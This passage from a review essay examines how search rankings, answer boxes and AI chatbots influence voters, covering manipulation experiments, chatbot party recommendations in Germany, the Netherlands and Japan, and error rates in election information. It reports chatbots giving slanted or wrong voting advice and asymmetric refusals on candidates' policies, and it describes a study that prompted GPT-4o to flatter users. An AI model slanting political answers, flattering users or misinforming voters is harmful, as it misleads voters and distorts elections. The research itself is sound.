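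Most of these replications come from Epstein's own institute and use the same mock search engine and much the same procedure. They make it unlikely that the original result was due to chance, but they share any weakness in its design.

### One answer instead of thirty links

In 2014, Google began placing a box with a single answer above some of its search results, and voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa gave only one answer. For *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments with 1,736 Americans, again using Australian candidates, to measure how far such answers move undecided voters.

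Researchers first added a biased answer box to search results with the same bias. Manipulation power rose only from 44.1% to 48.7%, which could be chance, but people clicked on 21% fewer results. The researchers then put the box above results that alternated between the candidates. With the box as the only source of bias, manipulation power was 38.6%, while the votes of people who saw the same results without a box did not change reliably. The box's wording was blunt, with one version beginning by calling Tony Abbott the better candidate and describing Julia Gillard as clueless about education.

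The third experiment came closest to a conversation. Participants chose questions from a list of ten and heard spoken replies from a simulated Alexa. The biased groups heard nearly identical replies with the candidates' names swapped. One group heard that Scott Morrison wanted closer ties with the United States and Bill Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China, and the other heard the reverse. Some groups also heard one answer favoring the other candidate, to disguise the bias.

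| Answers heard | Manipulation power | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% | 4.9% |
| 4, all for one side | 59.5% | 23.5% |
| 4, one of them for the other side | 59.2% | 5.1% |
| 6, all for one side | 65.8% | 40.7% |
| 6, one of them for the other side | 50.0% | 7.1% |

If the participants had started out evenly split, a single answer would have moved about 22% of them. But they knew almost nothing about either politician beyond a biography of about 120 words, so one claim about foreign policy was much of the information they had. The experiment also had no group that received the same claims from a newspaper or a leaflet, so it cannot show how much of the shift was due to the voice assistant and how much to the claims.

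People who noticed the bias in a single answer sometimes resisted it. When a biased answer box appeared above balanced results, manipulation power was 12.5% among those who noticed the bias and 44.4% among the others. When people heard four spoken answers favoring one side, it was 21.7% among those who noticed and 75.0% among the others, but with six answers there was no clear difference. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people have learned to trust the order of a list even when it looks lopsided, but have no such habit with a single answer. The groups who noticed were small, with 36 people in the four-answer condition, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

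### From the mock search engine to a real election

Nearly all of these experiments measured preferences minutes after a single session, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect may be short-lived. Epstein's main reply is that real voters would see biased results repeatedly. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) analysed 528 Americans who in May 2016 had not yet decided how to vote in the presidential election. Manipulation power rose from 14.3% after one biased search to 20.2% after a second and 22.6% after a third, so repetition added to the effect, but by less each time. Three searches in a row do not show whether a preference lasts. By comparison, the effect of voting advice applications on party choice fell by more than half between the day people used them and the election.

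The same study addresses the objection that participants did not know the candidates, because its participants rated their familiarity with both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton at about 8 out of 10. One search still had an effect, but it was well under half the size of the effect the institute had found with Australian politicians, which fits the drop in India. The researchers had excluded people who clicked on no pages, who were probably the people a ranking would affect least. They also did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publish their analysis plan beforehand.

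Participants also saw no competing sources during the session, whereas voters hear from news media, campaigns and friends. Epstein and Li argue that rankings are unusually hard to counter. An opponent can answer an attack advertisement with another one, but about 92% of searches outside mainland China go through one search engine, and no rival campaign can correct its results. This is a fair point about search engines, but voters still hear from other sources, and Le Pennec and Pons credit the steady stream of information from these sources with most of the change in vote choices during a campaign. The Indian experiment is the best guide here because its participants had already heard weeks of campaigning, but it could not capture what they heard between the search and the vote.

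Epstein's claims about real elections go much further than his experiments. In his Senate testimony he said that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Clinton in 2016 and could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024. In a chapter on ProMarket he wrote that the company had likely been determining the outcomes of more than a quarter of the world's national elections. These claims require evidence that Google's results consistently favored one side, and that the shifts measured with the mock search engine also occur among voters in general.

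Epstein's evidence that search results are politically biased comes from a monitoring project that records what volunteers see on their own computers, including 2,742 voters in ten swing states in 2022. Other researchers dispute that the results are biased at all, and Epstein and colleagues leave the question outside their 2025 study. Biased results would not prove intent either. According to the answer bot study, an earlier finding of liberal bias in Google's news boxes might only mean that left-leaning stories are more numerous. Emails leaked in 2018 show Google employees discussing changes to search to counter Trump's 2017 travel ban, but the company said it never made any of them. The experiments show how a biased ranking could affect undecided people who search and read, whether or not real rankings are biased or anyone has biased them on purpose.

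### When the list becomes a composed answer

Every participant who used Kadoodle could reach all 30 pages, including those for the other side, and the labels in the alert experiment worked partly by sending people to those opposing pages. A chatbot writes one reply, and even when it adds links, the voter cannot see which pages or arguments it left out. The share of searches that ended without a click was already rising before chatbots became popular, from about 44% in 2016 to about 65% in 2020.

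A chatbot user can, however, ask follow-up questions. With the simulated Alexa, further questions brought more answers, usually with the same lean, and both the effect and participants' suspicion grew. Those participants chose their questions from a fixed list and could not object to the answers. A chatbot user can ask for a source, or for the best case against a candidate, and get it faster than by searching, though the same system writes that case. Follow-up questions also reveal what the voter cares about, so the next reply can address it more directly than a general web page would. Trials comparing chatbots with web search have mostly tested what people learn rather than how their votes change.

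A ranking is also easier to examine than a chatbot's answer. In the alert study, raters scored every page from −5 (favours Cameron) to +5 (favours Miliband), and the researchers combined the scores and positions into one number for each order. The ranking that favoured Cameron came to −2.86, the one that favoured Miliband to 2.83 and the alternating one to −0.39. The researchers could then correct the bias by reordering the pages. A chatbot's answer has no ranked pages to score or reorder. Its lean depends on which facts the chatbot includes and how it words them, and both can vary between users, so researchers have to ask the same question many times and rate the replies to find a lean.

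## When a chatbot recommends a party or candidate

When a voter asks a chatbot whom to vote for, it must infer the voter's positions from their own words, weight each issue, fill in what the parties stand for and choose a party or candidate, all while generating a single piece of text. Unlike a voting advice application, it has no table of party positions or matching rule. It draws the party positions from patterns in its training text or, if it searches the web, from the pages the search returns. Training text stops at a cutoff date, so a reply without a search will miss campaign promises made after that date. The user's earlier conversations can also affect the answer.

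OpenAI announced before the 2024 American election that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even on request. But Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually named a party when pressed. The replies tend to explain the choice in terms of the voter's policy views and priorities, much as a voting advice application would. Researchers can therefore give chatbots a voter's profile and compare the recommendation with the match from a conventional application.

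### What the models know about the parties

*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) is a test built from 418 statements in the German Wahl-O-Mat, covering ten state elections and one federal election. For each election, parties officially answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" to 38 statements. The published version (2025) concludes that six commercial models had a limited ability to state party positions correctly, particularly those of centrist parties.

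A role-play in the earlier version shows that ChatGPT-3.5 did not clearly distinguish the parties. The researchers told it to answer as each of six parliamentary group leaders, giving it the politician's name, party and a few biographical details. They compared its answers with every party's official ones, scoring 1 for the same answer, 0.5 if only one side was neutral and 0 for opposite answers. The answers fit the politician's own party best in only three of the six roles. As Alice Weidel of the far-right AfD, the model had 56% agreement with the AfD and 64% with the conservative CDU/CSU. As the leader of the liberal FDP group, it had 61% agreement with the FDP and 60% with the Social Democrats (SPD).

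Models newer than ChatGPT-3.5 also struggle to report parties' positions accurately. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, asked 39 models for 4,788 official positions of 64 German parties from the last four federal elections. The two best models were right 67.1% of the time, compared with 47.5% for always guessing "agree". At that rate, a model would get about a dozen of a party's 38 Wahl-O-Mat answers wrong, enough to change the ranking of parties that differ on only a few statements. European models did no better on German parties than American or Chinese ones. The test may understate the accuracy a voter would get today, because it includes many tiny parties that few people ask about and because the ten best models all date from 2025 or earlier.

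Chatbots built specifically to inform voters can still be inaccurate. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025), a study from TU Dortmund University, compared two AI voting aids from the 2025 German campaign with the parties' Wahl-O-Mat answers. Wahl.chat deviated from the parties' answers in one case out of four, and wahlweise.info in one out of two. The tools' answers also depended heavily on how the user phrased the question.

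### Invented voters in the Netherlands

The Dutch data protection authority tested the voting advice chatbots give before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. It used statements from the voting advice applications StemWijzer and Kieskompas to build voter profiles that fitted the positions of particular parties. It then asked four chatbots for the three best parties for each profile and checked whether the advice matched the party on which the profile was based. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the chatbot of the French company Mistral (Al Jazeera, *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns*, 2025).

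The chatbots' top recommendation was either Geert Wilders' radical-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, according to the authority's press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). If the authority built the same number of profiles for each of the ten parties the release mentions, an accurate tool would have put those two first about 20% of the time. One chatbot's share was above 80%, so the other three must have averaged about half, and the advice voters got depended partly on which chatbot they used. D66, the liberal party that won the election eight days after the warning, seldom came first. The farmers' party BBB, the Christian democratic CDA, the Calvinist SGP and DENK almost never did, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

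The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' later half-yearly report, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), calls this a vacuum cleaner effect ("stofzuigereffect"). Chatbots mostly directed progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and conservative ones to the PVV, while parties in the political centre almost never appeared.

The profiles came from the parties' own positions, so each had a known right answer and the errors are hard to dispute. But few real voters agree with any one party on everything. The test therefore shows that chatbots fail on easy cases, but gives little indication of how often ordinary voters would get poor advice. The 56% also counts only the party ranked first, and a voter who reads all three suggestions may still find the right party among them.

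AI tools seem to do even worse on local elections. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, news outlets reported that AI-built voting aids gave wrong information in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen, and that one recommended parties that were not standing. The interior minister told parliament that such tools remain unreliable even under very strict instructions (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2026). According to the blog of the software vendor Beeble, a weaker source, the data protection authority also tested five general chatbots on municipal elections, and fewer than 1% of their recommendations mentioned a specific local party.

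### Real voters in Germany

Atkinson and Saproza used real people instead of invented profiles. Their sample was the 6,022 respondents to the German Longitudinal Election Study, an academic survey, who said they had voted in the 2025 federal election. Each respondent gave a position from 1 to 11 on three issues (taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate protection against economic growth) and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these numbers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and asked it which party each person should vote for. They compared its choice with the person's actual vote and with an expert-based match, which applied the weighted city-block rule to party positions from a survey of country experts.

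Gemini chose the same party as the expert-based match for 68% of respondents. For just over half of respondents, Gemini's choice was closer to them on the three issues than the party they had voted for. For just over a third, it was the party they had voted for, and for about 12% it was further away. Congruence rose by 7.84 points on average, about the same as moving 1.5 points closer to one's party on a single issue of the highest importance. The worst possible mismatch is 150 points, for someone who gives all three issues top weight.

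Some gain over real votes was almost inevitable, because Gemini considered only the three issues on which the researchers then measured congruence, whereas people also vote on candidates, past performance and many other issues. Atkinson and Saproza accordingly call this measure an initial test. The comparison with the expert-based match is more demanding, and there Gemini's errors favoured the AfD. Gemini recommended the party to 29% of respondents, against 19 to 20% under the expert-based match and just under 15% who said they had voted for it. It recommended the socialist party Die Linke to under 2%, against 5% under the expert-based match, and hardly ever recommended the BSW, a newer party that broke away from Die Linke.

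Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the expert-based match would have sent to the CDU/CSU or the FDP, and most of the recommendations that Die Linke lost went to the SPD. In these cases, Gemini usually chose the correct political bloc but the wrong party within it. Such errors are still serious where most voters choose only between parties in the same bloc, as they did in the Dutch election of 2025.

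The gains were larger for people who know less about politics. After adjusting for the party each person had voted for, the researchers estimated a 43% larger gain for the respondents least interested in politics than for the most interested, and a 32% larger gain for the least educated than for the most educated. These voters had more to gain because their own choices had been less congruent. Gemini's advice fell short of the expert-based match by about the same amount regardless of education or interest, so it was about equally accurate for everyone. But Gemini received everyone's views as numbers in the same format. In a conversation, people who rarely follow politics would have to put their views into words, and the advice might be less accurate.

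The study tested only one model, and many parties look alike when compared on just three issues. The researchers sent Gemini the profiles in files of 20, which is unlike a conversation with one voter. They say Gemini received only preferences and priorities, but their description of the files lists the party each person had voted for among the columns they kept. If the votes were in the files, Gemini could have used them, and its agreement with the voters' own choices would mean little.

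### Chatbots that search the web in Japan

In the last week before Japan's lower house election of 8 February 2026, Andrew Hall of Stanford University and Sho Miyazaki of Waseda University asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to recommend a party for synthetic voter profiles. The models had web search switched on. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* describes the 36,300 profiles, which varied in gender, region and views on 12 issues, including defence spending, nuclear power, the consumption tax and whether married couples may keep separate surnames.

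The models' recommendations followed a voter's stated policy views far more than stereotypes about gender or region. Changing the views in a profile shifted the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing gender or region shifted them by 0.5 to 7. But when the views leaned left, all five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held broadly similar positions on the same issues. A general preference for the left does not explain this result, because when profiles included no policy views, three of the five models often recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party and four rarely recommended the Communists.

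Hall and Miyazaki trace the Japanese Communist Party recommendations to the sources the models cited. The party publishes a daily newspaper, *Akahata*, on an open website, while Japan's major news outlets block AI companies' crawlers, largely over copyright. The party's website and newspaper were among the most cited sources, and the models classified the newspaper as news media. The citations make this explanation plausible but don't prove it, because a model might cite a party's newspaper when it was already going to recommend that party. Repeating the questions with the newspaper blocked would show whether access to it affects the recommendations.

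### Why the advice piles up on a few parties

Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training text because its rise has attracted so much coverage, while smaller parties appear less. This fits the near absence of Die Linke, the BSW and Dutch local parties. It also partly fits the Dutch result, since the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were the two largest parties in the 2023 election. But prominence alone does not explain why the liberal-conservative VVD, which won only one seat fewer than GroenLinks-PvdA, rarely came first, or why the CDA, which has supplied three prime ministers, almost never did.

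Parties with sharp positions may also be easier to match with voters. The usual matching rules favour the party closest to the voter, but some political scientists think that voters prefer a party that takes their side strongly, even if it goes further than they would. This directional rule measures each position as its distance from the neutral point and multiplies the voter's number by the party's. Suppose a voter and a centre-right party both stand at 8 on an 11-point immigration scale where 6 is neutral, and a far-right party stands at 11. The centre-right party is closer to the voter, with a distance of 0 against 3, but the far-right party scores higher under the directional rule, with 2 × 5 = 10 against 2 × 2 = 4. A chatbot whose replies followed this rule would recommend the AfD or the PVV to moderately conservative voters. Atkinson and Saproza list this as one possible explanation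 but did not test it. They also point out that Gemini may place the CDU/CSU closer to the centre on immigration than the experts do, which would have the same result.

But sharpness does not explain the left side of the Dutch and German results. The Dutch SP and Die Linke both stand further left on economic policy than GroenLinks-PvdA and the SPD, the parties that displaced them in the recommendations. The chatbots seem to first place the voter on the left or right, then name the party that their training text most strongly associates with that side. This would explain why they rarely recommend centrist parties, since a voter with mixed views gives no clear signal, and why Gemini tends to err inside the right bloc. This explanation is inferred from the results, and nobody has tested it inside a model.

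Outdated information probably matters less. It could explain why the models rarely recommended the BSW, which was founded only in January 2024, but not why they rarely recommended parties as old as the CDA and Die Linke. The Japanese models could search for current news, yet they still mostly recommended one party. When a model searches the web, its recommendations depend less on its training text and more on which websites its crawler is allowed to read.

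The recommendations also do not simply follow the opinions that models give when asked for their own. In the Dortmund study, GPT-4o's own answers to the Wahl-O-Mat agreed most with Die Linke, at 81%. The answers of most models tested on German politics lean the same way. If Gemini's do too, that lean did not carry over into its advice, which almost never named the party.

### Is the advice worth having?

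The best argument for chatbot voting advice is that it could reach people whom voting advice applications miss, because chatbots are already built into apps that millions of people use for other things. Voters can also raise any issue in ordinary language instead of responding to a fixed list of statements. The German results suggest that the least informed would gain most. The relevant comparison is with how people vote now, and Gemini improved congruence for about four times as many respondents as it harmed.

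Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, tested a GPT-4o chatbot of this kind with 331 Germans before the 2024 European election. It answered open questions, then put ten policy statements to the user and ranked the parties. Participants found it simple and flexible, and those with less education were more likely to feel informed. But the information may have been inaccurate, because the chatbot relied on the model's training for the parties' positions and had no party programmes to consult. The same model got only 62% of positions right in the test by Dalerci and colleagues. Older tools had also already reached most of the participants, 88% of whom had used Wahl-O-Mat.

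It is also unclear whether uninterested voters would ask a chatbot for advice. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports a survey in which 17.2% of Dutch respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of those over 54. Young people already use voting advice applications the most, so chatbots may mostly reach the same age group.

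The first objection, made by the data protection authority, is that nobody can find out why a chatbot gave a voter a particular recommendation, whereas voters, researchers and journalists can check a conventional tool. Researchers can still measure a chatbot's behaviour from outside, as all these tests did, and Atkinson and Saproza argue that good results on such benchmarks could justify some trust. But individual voters cannot tell from an average whether they are among the half who gain or the 12% who lose. The errors also do not cancel out, because thousands of people who consult the same model all get advice with the same tilt. That tilt may change with the next version or when a newspaper blocks a crawler. Parties also have a reason to publish text for chatbots to find, and Hall and Miyazaki expect them to do so.

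When a chatbot names only one party or candidate, the user also can't see how close the others came. StemWijzer and Kieskompas show where the user stands in relation to all the parties, so a near tie is visible. A chatbot can produce such a list too, but its percentages would come from the same untraceable process as the recommendation.

The effect on an election depends on whether people follow the advice, and none of the three tests involved voters reading it. As a rough calculation, suppose that a tenth of German voters asked a chatbot and that it put the AfD first 10 percentage points too often, as Gemini did. One voter in 100 would then see the AfD ranked first instead of another party. If a chatbot's top recommendation won votes at the 2 to 6% rate that Frese and colleagues measured for voting advice applications, the AfD would gain two to six votes in every 10,000. If half of that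 1% followed the chatbot's advice, the AfD would gain half a percentage point. The lower estimate is safer because it comes from observed behaviour, but people may give more weight to an answer that responds to their own words than to a ranked list.

Better data would remove some of these errors. Hall and Miyazaki propose that election commissions publish party positions in a nonpartisan, machine-readable form. A chatbot with this data would no longer have to infer what the parties stand for, and its advice would depend less on which newspapers it can access. It would still need a way to turn a voter's values into a choice of party. Hall treats this as a separate problem, and no chatbot developer has published a rule for doing so.

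## What voters learn from neutral answers, and what chatbots get wrong

Most people who brought up the 2026 American midterms with Claude wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), requests for help deciding how to vote were much more common in lower-profile contests such as judicial races and ballot measures. An answer that gives only information can still affect a vote, either because the voter learns something from it or because it is wrong.

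### Chatbots against web search

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of randomised trials with 2,858 people, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared chatbots with ordinary web search. In the first trial, 1,147 British residents rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, picked at random, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated all the statements again. Ratings on the two topics a person had not researched showed how much answers change when people simply see the same statements twice.

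Both before and after the research, people agreed with true statements about one point more than with false ones on a seven-point scale. Research widened that gap by roughly two fifths, and it made almost no difference whether people used a chatbot or a search engine. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the gain from research was 0.26 and the extra gain from using a chatbot was 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.13. So a chatbot could have taught people anywhere from about a third less than a search engine to about half more. The trial does not establish that the two tools are equal, because the researchers report that the margin of error encloses the range of differences they had defined as too small to matter, when it would have to lie inside that range. The trial does make a large disadvantage for chatbots unlikely. Chatbot users also finished about two minutes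 sooner, in 18 minutes on average.

Researching a topic also shifted people's opinions on it. They agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, by about the same amount with either tool. The trial cannot show whether this shift came from the facts themselves, the sources people found or the kind of person who signs up for online studies. But it does mean that reading about an issue can change someone's political views even when nobody is trying to persuade them.

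In a further study, 1,711 people used GPT-4o with either its default prompt or a system prompt that told it to flatter the user's existing view or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Knowledge gains were the same whichever prompt it had. This study had no search group, so the comparison with search rests on the first trial. The study is also weak evidence that the persuasion failed. If the chatbot pushed one person towards a true statement and another away from it, the two changes would cancel out in the average, as they did when researchers counted only how many users of voting advice applications switched parties. Lin and colleagues measured movement towards the side the chatbot argued for and found an effect.

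None of these trials measured voting intentions, and they used short sessions and models that mostly could not search the web. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. That is a fair conclusion about the average knowledge of people who look up much-discussed national issues, but it applies less to questions about a local race or a registration deadline.

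### Chatbots that answer from an official guide

A source-grounded chatbot answers from a fixed set of documents that its builder chose. When a user asks a question, the software searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to the language model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model still writes the reply and can misread a passage, but it relies much less on its training text for facts.

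Californians vote directly on many laws, and the state sends them an official guide to the measures, which ran to 144 pages in 2024. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) turned the guide into a chatbot, with a version for each of three measures, on the minimum wage, rent control, and penalties for theft and drug crimes. In October 2024 they randomly gave 1,463 California voters either the chatbot or the same part of the guide as a web page, then quizzed them while they could still consult it. Because both groups had the same information, any difference in scores came from the format.

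BallotBot made no difference on questions answered in the first lines of the guide. On questions that required reading further, its users were 18% more accurate and 10% faster. They were also about half as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer. When they could look up something that mattered to their own decision, they spent 80% longer on it and were 73% more likely to read about other measures afterward. A week later, without either source, the two groups scored the same. People who had opened BallotBot more often during that week did better, but they had chosen to use it more and may have been more interested in the first place.

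After the election, Ash and colleagues found no significant effect on reported turnout and imprecise null effects on the share voting "yes". With two groups of about 730 people, the margin of error on either figure is roughly 4 to 5 points each way, even if nobody drops out. For a single ballot measure, with about 490 participants, it is nearer 9 points. The study could easily have missed a shift large enough to decide a close referendum. The "yes" share is also a poor measure of the effect of information, since a clearer account of rent control might persuade a tenant to vote for it and a landlord to vote against. A better test would measure whether people's votes became more consistent with their own stated aims.

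A trial of another source-grounded chatbot included such a measure. A team at Stanford built an AI voter guide from Ballotpedia data, a nonpartisan encyclopaedia of American elections, and tested it during the 2024 campaign with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The comparison group used their preferred source of election information. *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that people who used the guide became more likely to say they would vote, became less hostile to the other party, and chose candidates who agreed more with their policy views. They also rated the guide as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased.

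The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it can't be used to estimate how many votes they would affect. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), an article on the same experiment, also reports the turnout result as an intention to vote, which people may not act on.

The result still seems to conflict with BallotBot's, but the BallotBot trial compared the chatbot with a good official guide that participants had open in front of them, whereas the Ballotpedia trial compared its guide with people's usual habits, which might mean a quick search or a glance at the news. The Ballotpedia result therefore combines the effect of the chat format with that of better information, and perhaps of spending longer on the ballot than usual. The BallotBot trial is more relevant to a government choosing between a chatbot and a web page,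 and the Ballotpedia trial to one that wants to know whether either would help people who now use neither.

*Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* describes three experiments in which young adults used a chatbot that drew on official party documents. They learned more about the parties' positions, but the effects on their vote preferences and opinions of the parties were weaker. The 2017 German trial of voting advice applications had a similar result. People seem to learn facts about parties easily, but a few new facts are often not enough to change a vote that also depends on party loyalty and the candidates.

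### Wrong dates and outdated rules

Ballotpedia's editors had checked the guide's facts before voters asked about them. General chatbots lack this check. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes tests from January 2024 in which reviewers, some of them election officials, rated about half of the answers from five models as inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message, which no American state allows.

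By autumn 2026 errors were much rarer but still common enough to matter. For the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, the consultancy Dewey Digital put popular Google autocomplete questions about 63 close midterm races to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report that 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote in an October sample contained a wrong or outdated fact. They judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. On these questions, one in three of Claude's answers contained a wrong or outdated fact, as did one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

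Anthropic objected that the researchers had sent some questions through its API, which lets programs query a model directly, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of a report by the broadcaster NPR. That comparison was internal, so it is hard to assess. OpenAI complained that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response. That complaint fits NPR's own test, in which reporters pressed chatbots to name candidates, better than it fits a list of common search queries. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

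The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, checked a smaller set of answers in more depth. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions for each state were ordinary, such as whether the voter could vote by mail, and five contained a false or misleading claim about elections. The researchers used official sources to write a full correct answer to each ordinary question, then scored the replies against it.

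Of the English answers to ordinary questions, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. The report counts only the last group as able to mislead voters, but it defines an incomplete answer as one that could also lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline, so 12% is a low estimate of the share that could mislead. GPT-5.5 was accurate and complete 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the models from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta scored between 61% and 66%.

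Many of the errors were rules that had once been correct:

| State | Frequent answer | Rule in 2026 | Risk to the voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Voters have five business days after the election to fix a mismatched signature | Five calendar days | Arriving too late |
| Minnesota | The witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any US citizen aged 18 or over | Failing to find a witness |
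| Pennsylvania | A wrong or missing date on the outer envelope can void a mail ballot | A date error alone cannot void it | Believing that a valid ballot is lost |

Old and new versions of a rule both stay online, and a model has far more text about the old one. Retrieving current documents helps. Replies that cited no sources, probably because the model had not searched the web, were complete only about a third of the time. A search can still return an old page, and all the models except Gemini gave the expired Arizona deadline. The models handled well-known falsehoods much better, refuting 91% of the false or misleading claims in English and endorsing about 1%, probably because journalists had already debunked most of those claims at length, whereas few people write about signature deadlines.

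Spanish speakers got worse answers. Only 55% of Spanish replies to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, and the rest mostly left out steps or exceptions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

### Why the error rates differ

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) seems to contradict these figures. The American nonprofit checked 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in January and February 2026 and found no factual errors, down from 8.2% and 6.9% the previous autumn. But it asked a limited set of standard questions about only three states and counted only verifiably false statements. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, by contrast, chose states whose rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and more than half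 of its ordinary questions concerned the peculiarities of one state. It also asked each model each question only once, and it reached five of the six models through an API, so voters using the apps may have seen better answers. The error rate for a typical American question about voting is probably below 12% but certainly above zero.

States United found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers, and Google's summaries did so in 55.6%. ChatGPT mentioned the site in almost every answer about polling places, because it couldn't look up the voter's precinct, but in only a third of its answers to other questions. A voter who gets a correct explanation of registration but no link still has to find where to register, and has no easy way to check whether the deadline has changed. In February, Google replaced many of its election summaries with lists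 of links. These gave voters more links than the summaries had, but no text explaining which one led to the official site.

Chatbots did worse at listing candidates. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, often because the field was still changing. The *Washington Post* asked six chatbots for a voter guide to an address in every American county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes guides that included a Missouri Senate race that did not exist and a House candidate who was not on the ballot. The chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time, a figure that mostly measures missing answers, although *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) calls it an error rate. When the chatbots did name a district, 22% of the answers were wrong,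 so they gave the right district for about four addresses in ten. These errors occurred even though OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged for partners to supply reliable election information.

Chatbots sometimes repeat false information from sources that also fooled people. In October 2026 the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted to inventing its surveys. In *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, Innovating for the Public Good (2026) traced the firm's numbers to chatbot answers about 15 midterm races, but *The New York Times* and other poll aggregators had used them too. A false poll can persuade voters that a race is already decided or that their preferred candidate has no chance.

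### How a wrong rule costs a vote

When a chatbot gets a voting rule wrong, it can keep someone from casting a ballot that counts without changing what they want, as persuasion would. An error at any step can be enough, whether in registering on time, going to the right place on the right day or returning a ballot by the deadline, bringing an accepted document, or correcting a problem afterwards.

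An Arizona voter whose ballot signature did not match the one on file had five calendar days after the election of Tuesday 3 November 2026 to fix it, which gave her until Sunday 8 November. The expired rule allowed five business days, which would have given her until Tuesday 10 November. If she trusted that rule and went to the election office on Monday, she would have been a day late. A pollster who asked about her voting intention at any point would have recorded the same candidate and the same certainty that she would vote, and the before-and-after questions in most chatbot experiments would also miss her lost vote.

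Errors that make voting sound easier than it is are the most dangerous, because the voter finds out too late. Errors that make it sound harder often lead only to some extra effort. A Pennsylvanian who believes that a missing date voids the ballot will probably date the envelope carefully. But someone who thinks that only a notary or a registered Minnesotan can witness an absentee ballot may give up on voting that way.

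Nobody has followed voters who received a wrong answer to see how many acted on it, so any estimate of lost votes depends on assumptions. Suppose that one voter in ten asks a chatbot how to vote and relies on one answer, that 5.9% of those answers could mislead, and that a quarter of the people who get such an answer fail to vote as a result. About 15 of every 10,000 voters would then lose their vote. If their preferences matched those of the rest of the electorate, the winner would not change. If they leaned 60 to 40 towards one candidate, that candidate's margin would fall by 3 votes in 10,000, or 0.03 percentage points. Each supporter who fails to vote reduces a candidate's margin by one vote, while each who switches to the opponent reduces it by two.

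Error rates vary with the chatbot, the state and the language of the question. A community in which many people ask in Spanish about a rule that has just changed could therefore lose many more votes than the estimate, which is based on an average. In a city council race decided by a few dozen votes, that could change the winner.

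## How an ordinary answer comes to be slanted

An answer can contain no factual errors and still favour one side through what it includes, its wording and the questions it leaves unanswered. For *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues asked 18 language models about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, then the expected presidential candidates. The models declined to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies 36% of the time, but declined for Trump's only 17% of the time. A voter who asked about both men's policies would have learned more about the negative effects of Trump's. Such a slant, meaning a systematic lean towards one party, candidate or position, can come from the model's training, what the user reveals, the web pages the chatbot finds or the company that runs it.

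### Leanings from training

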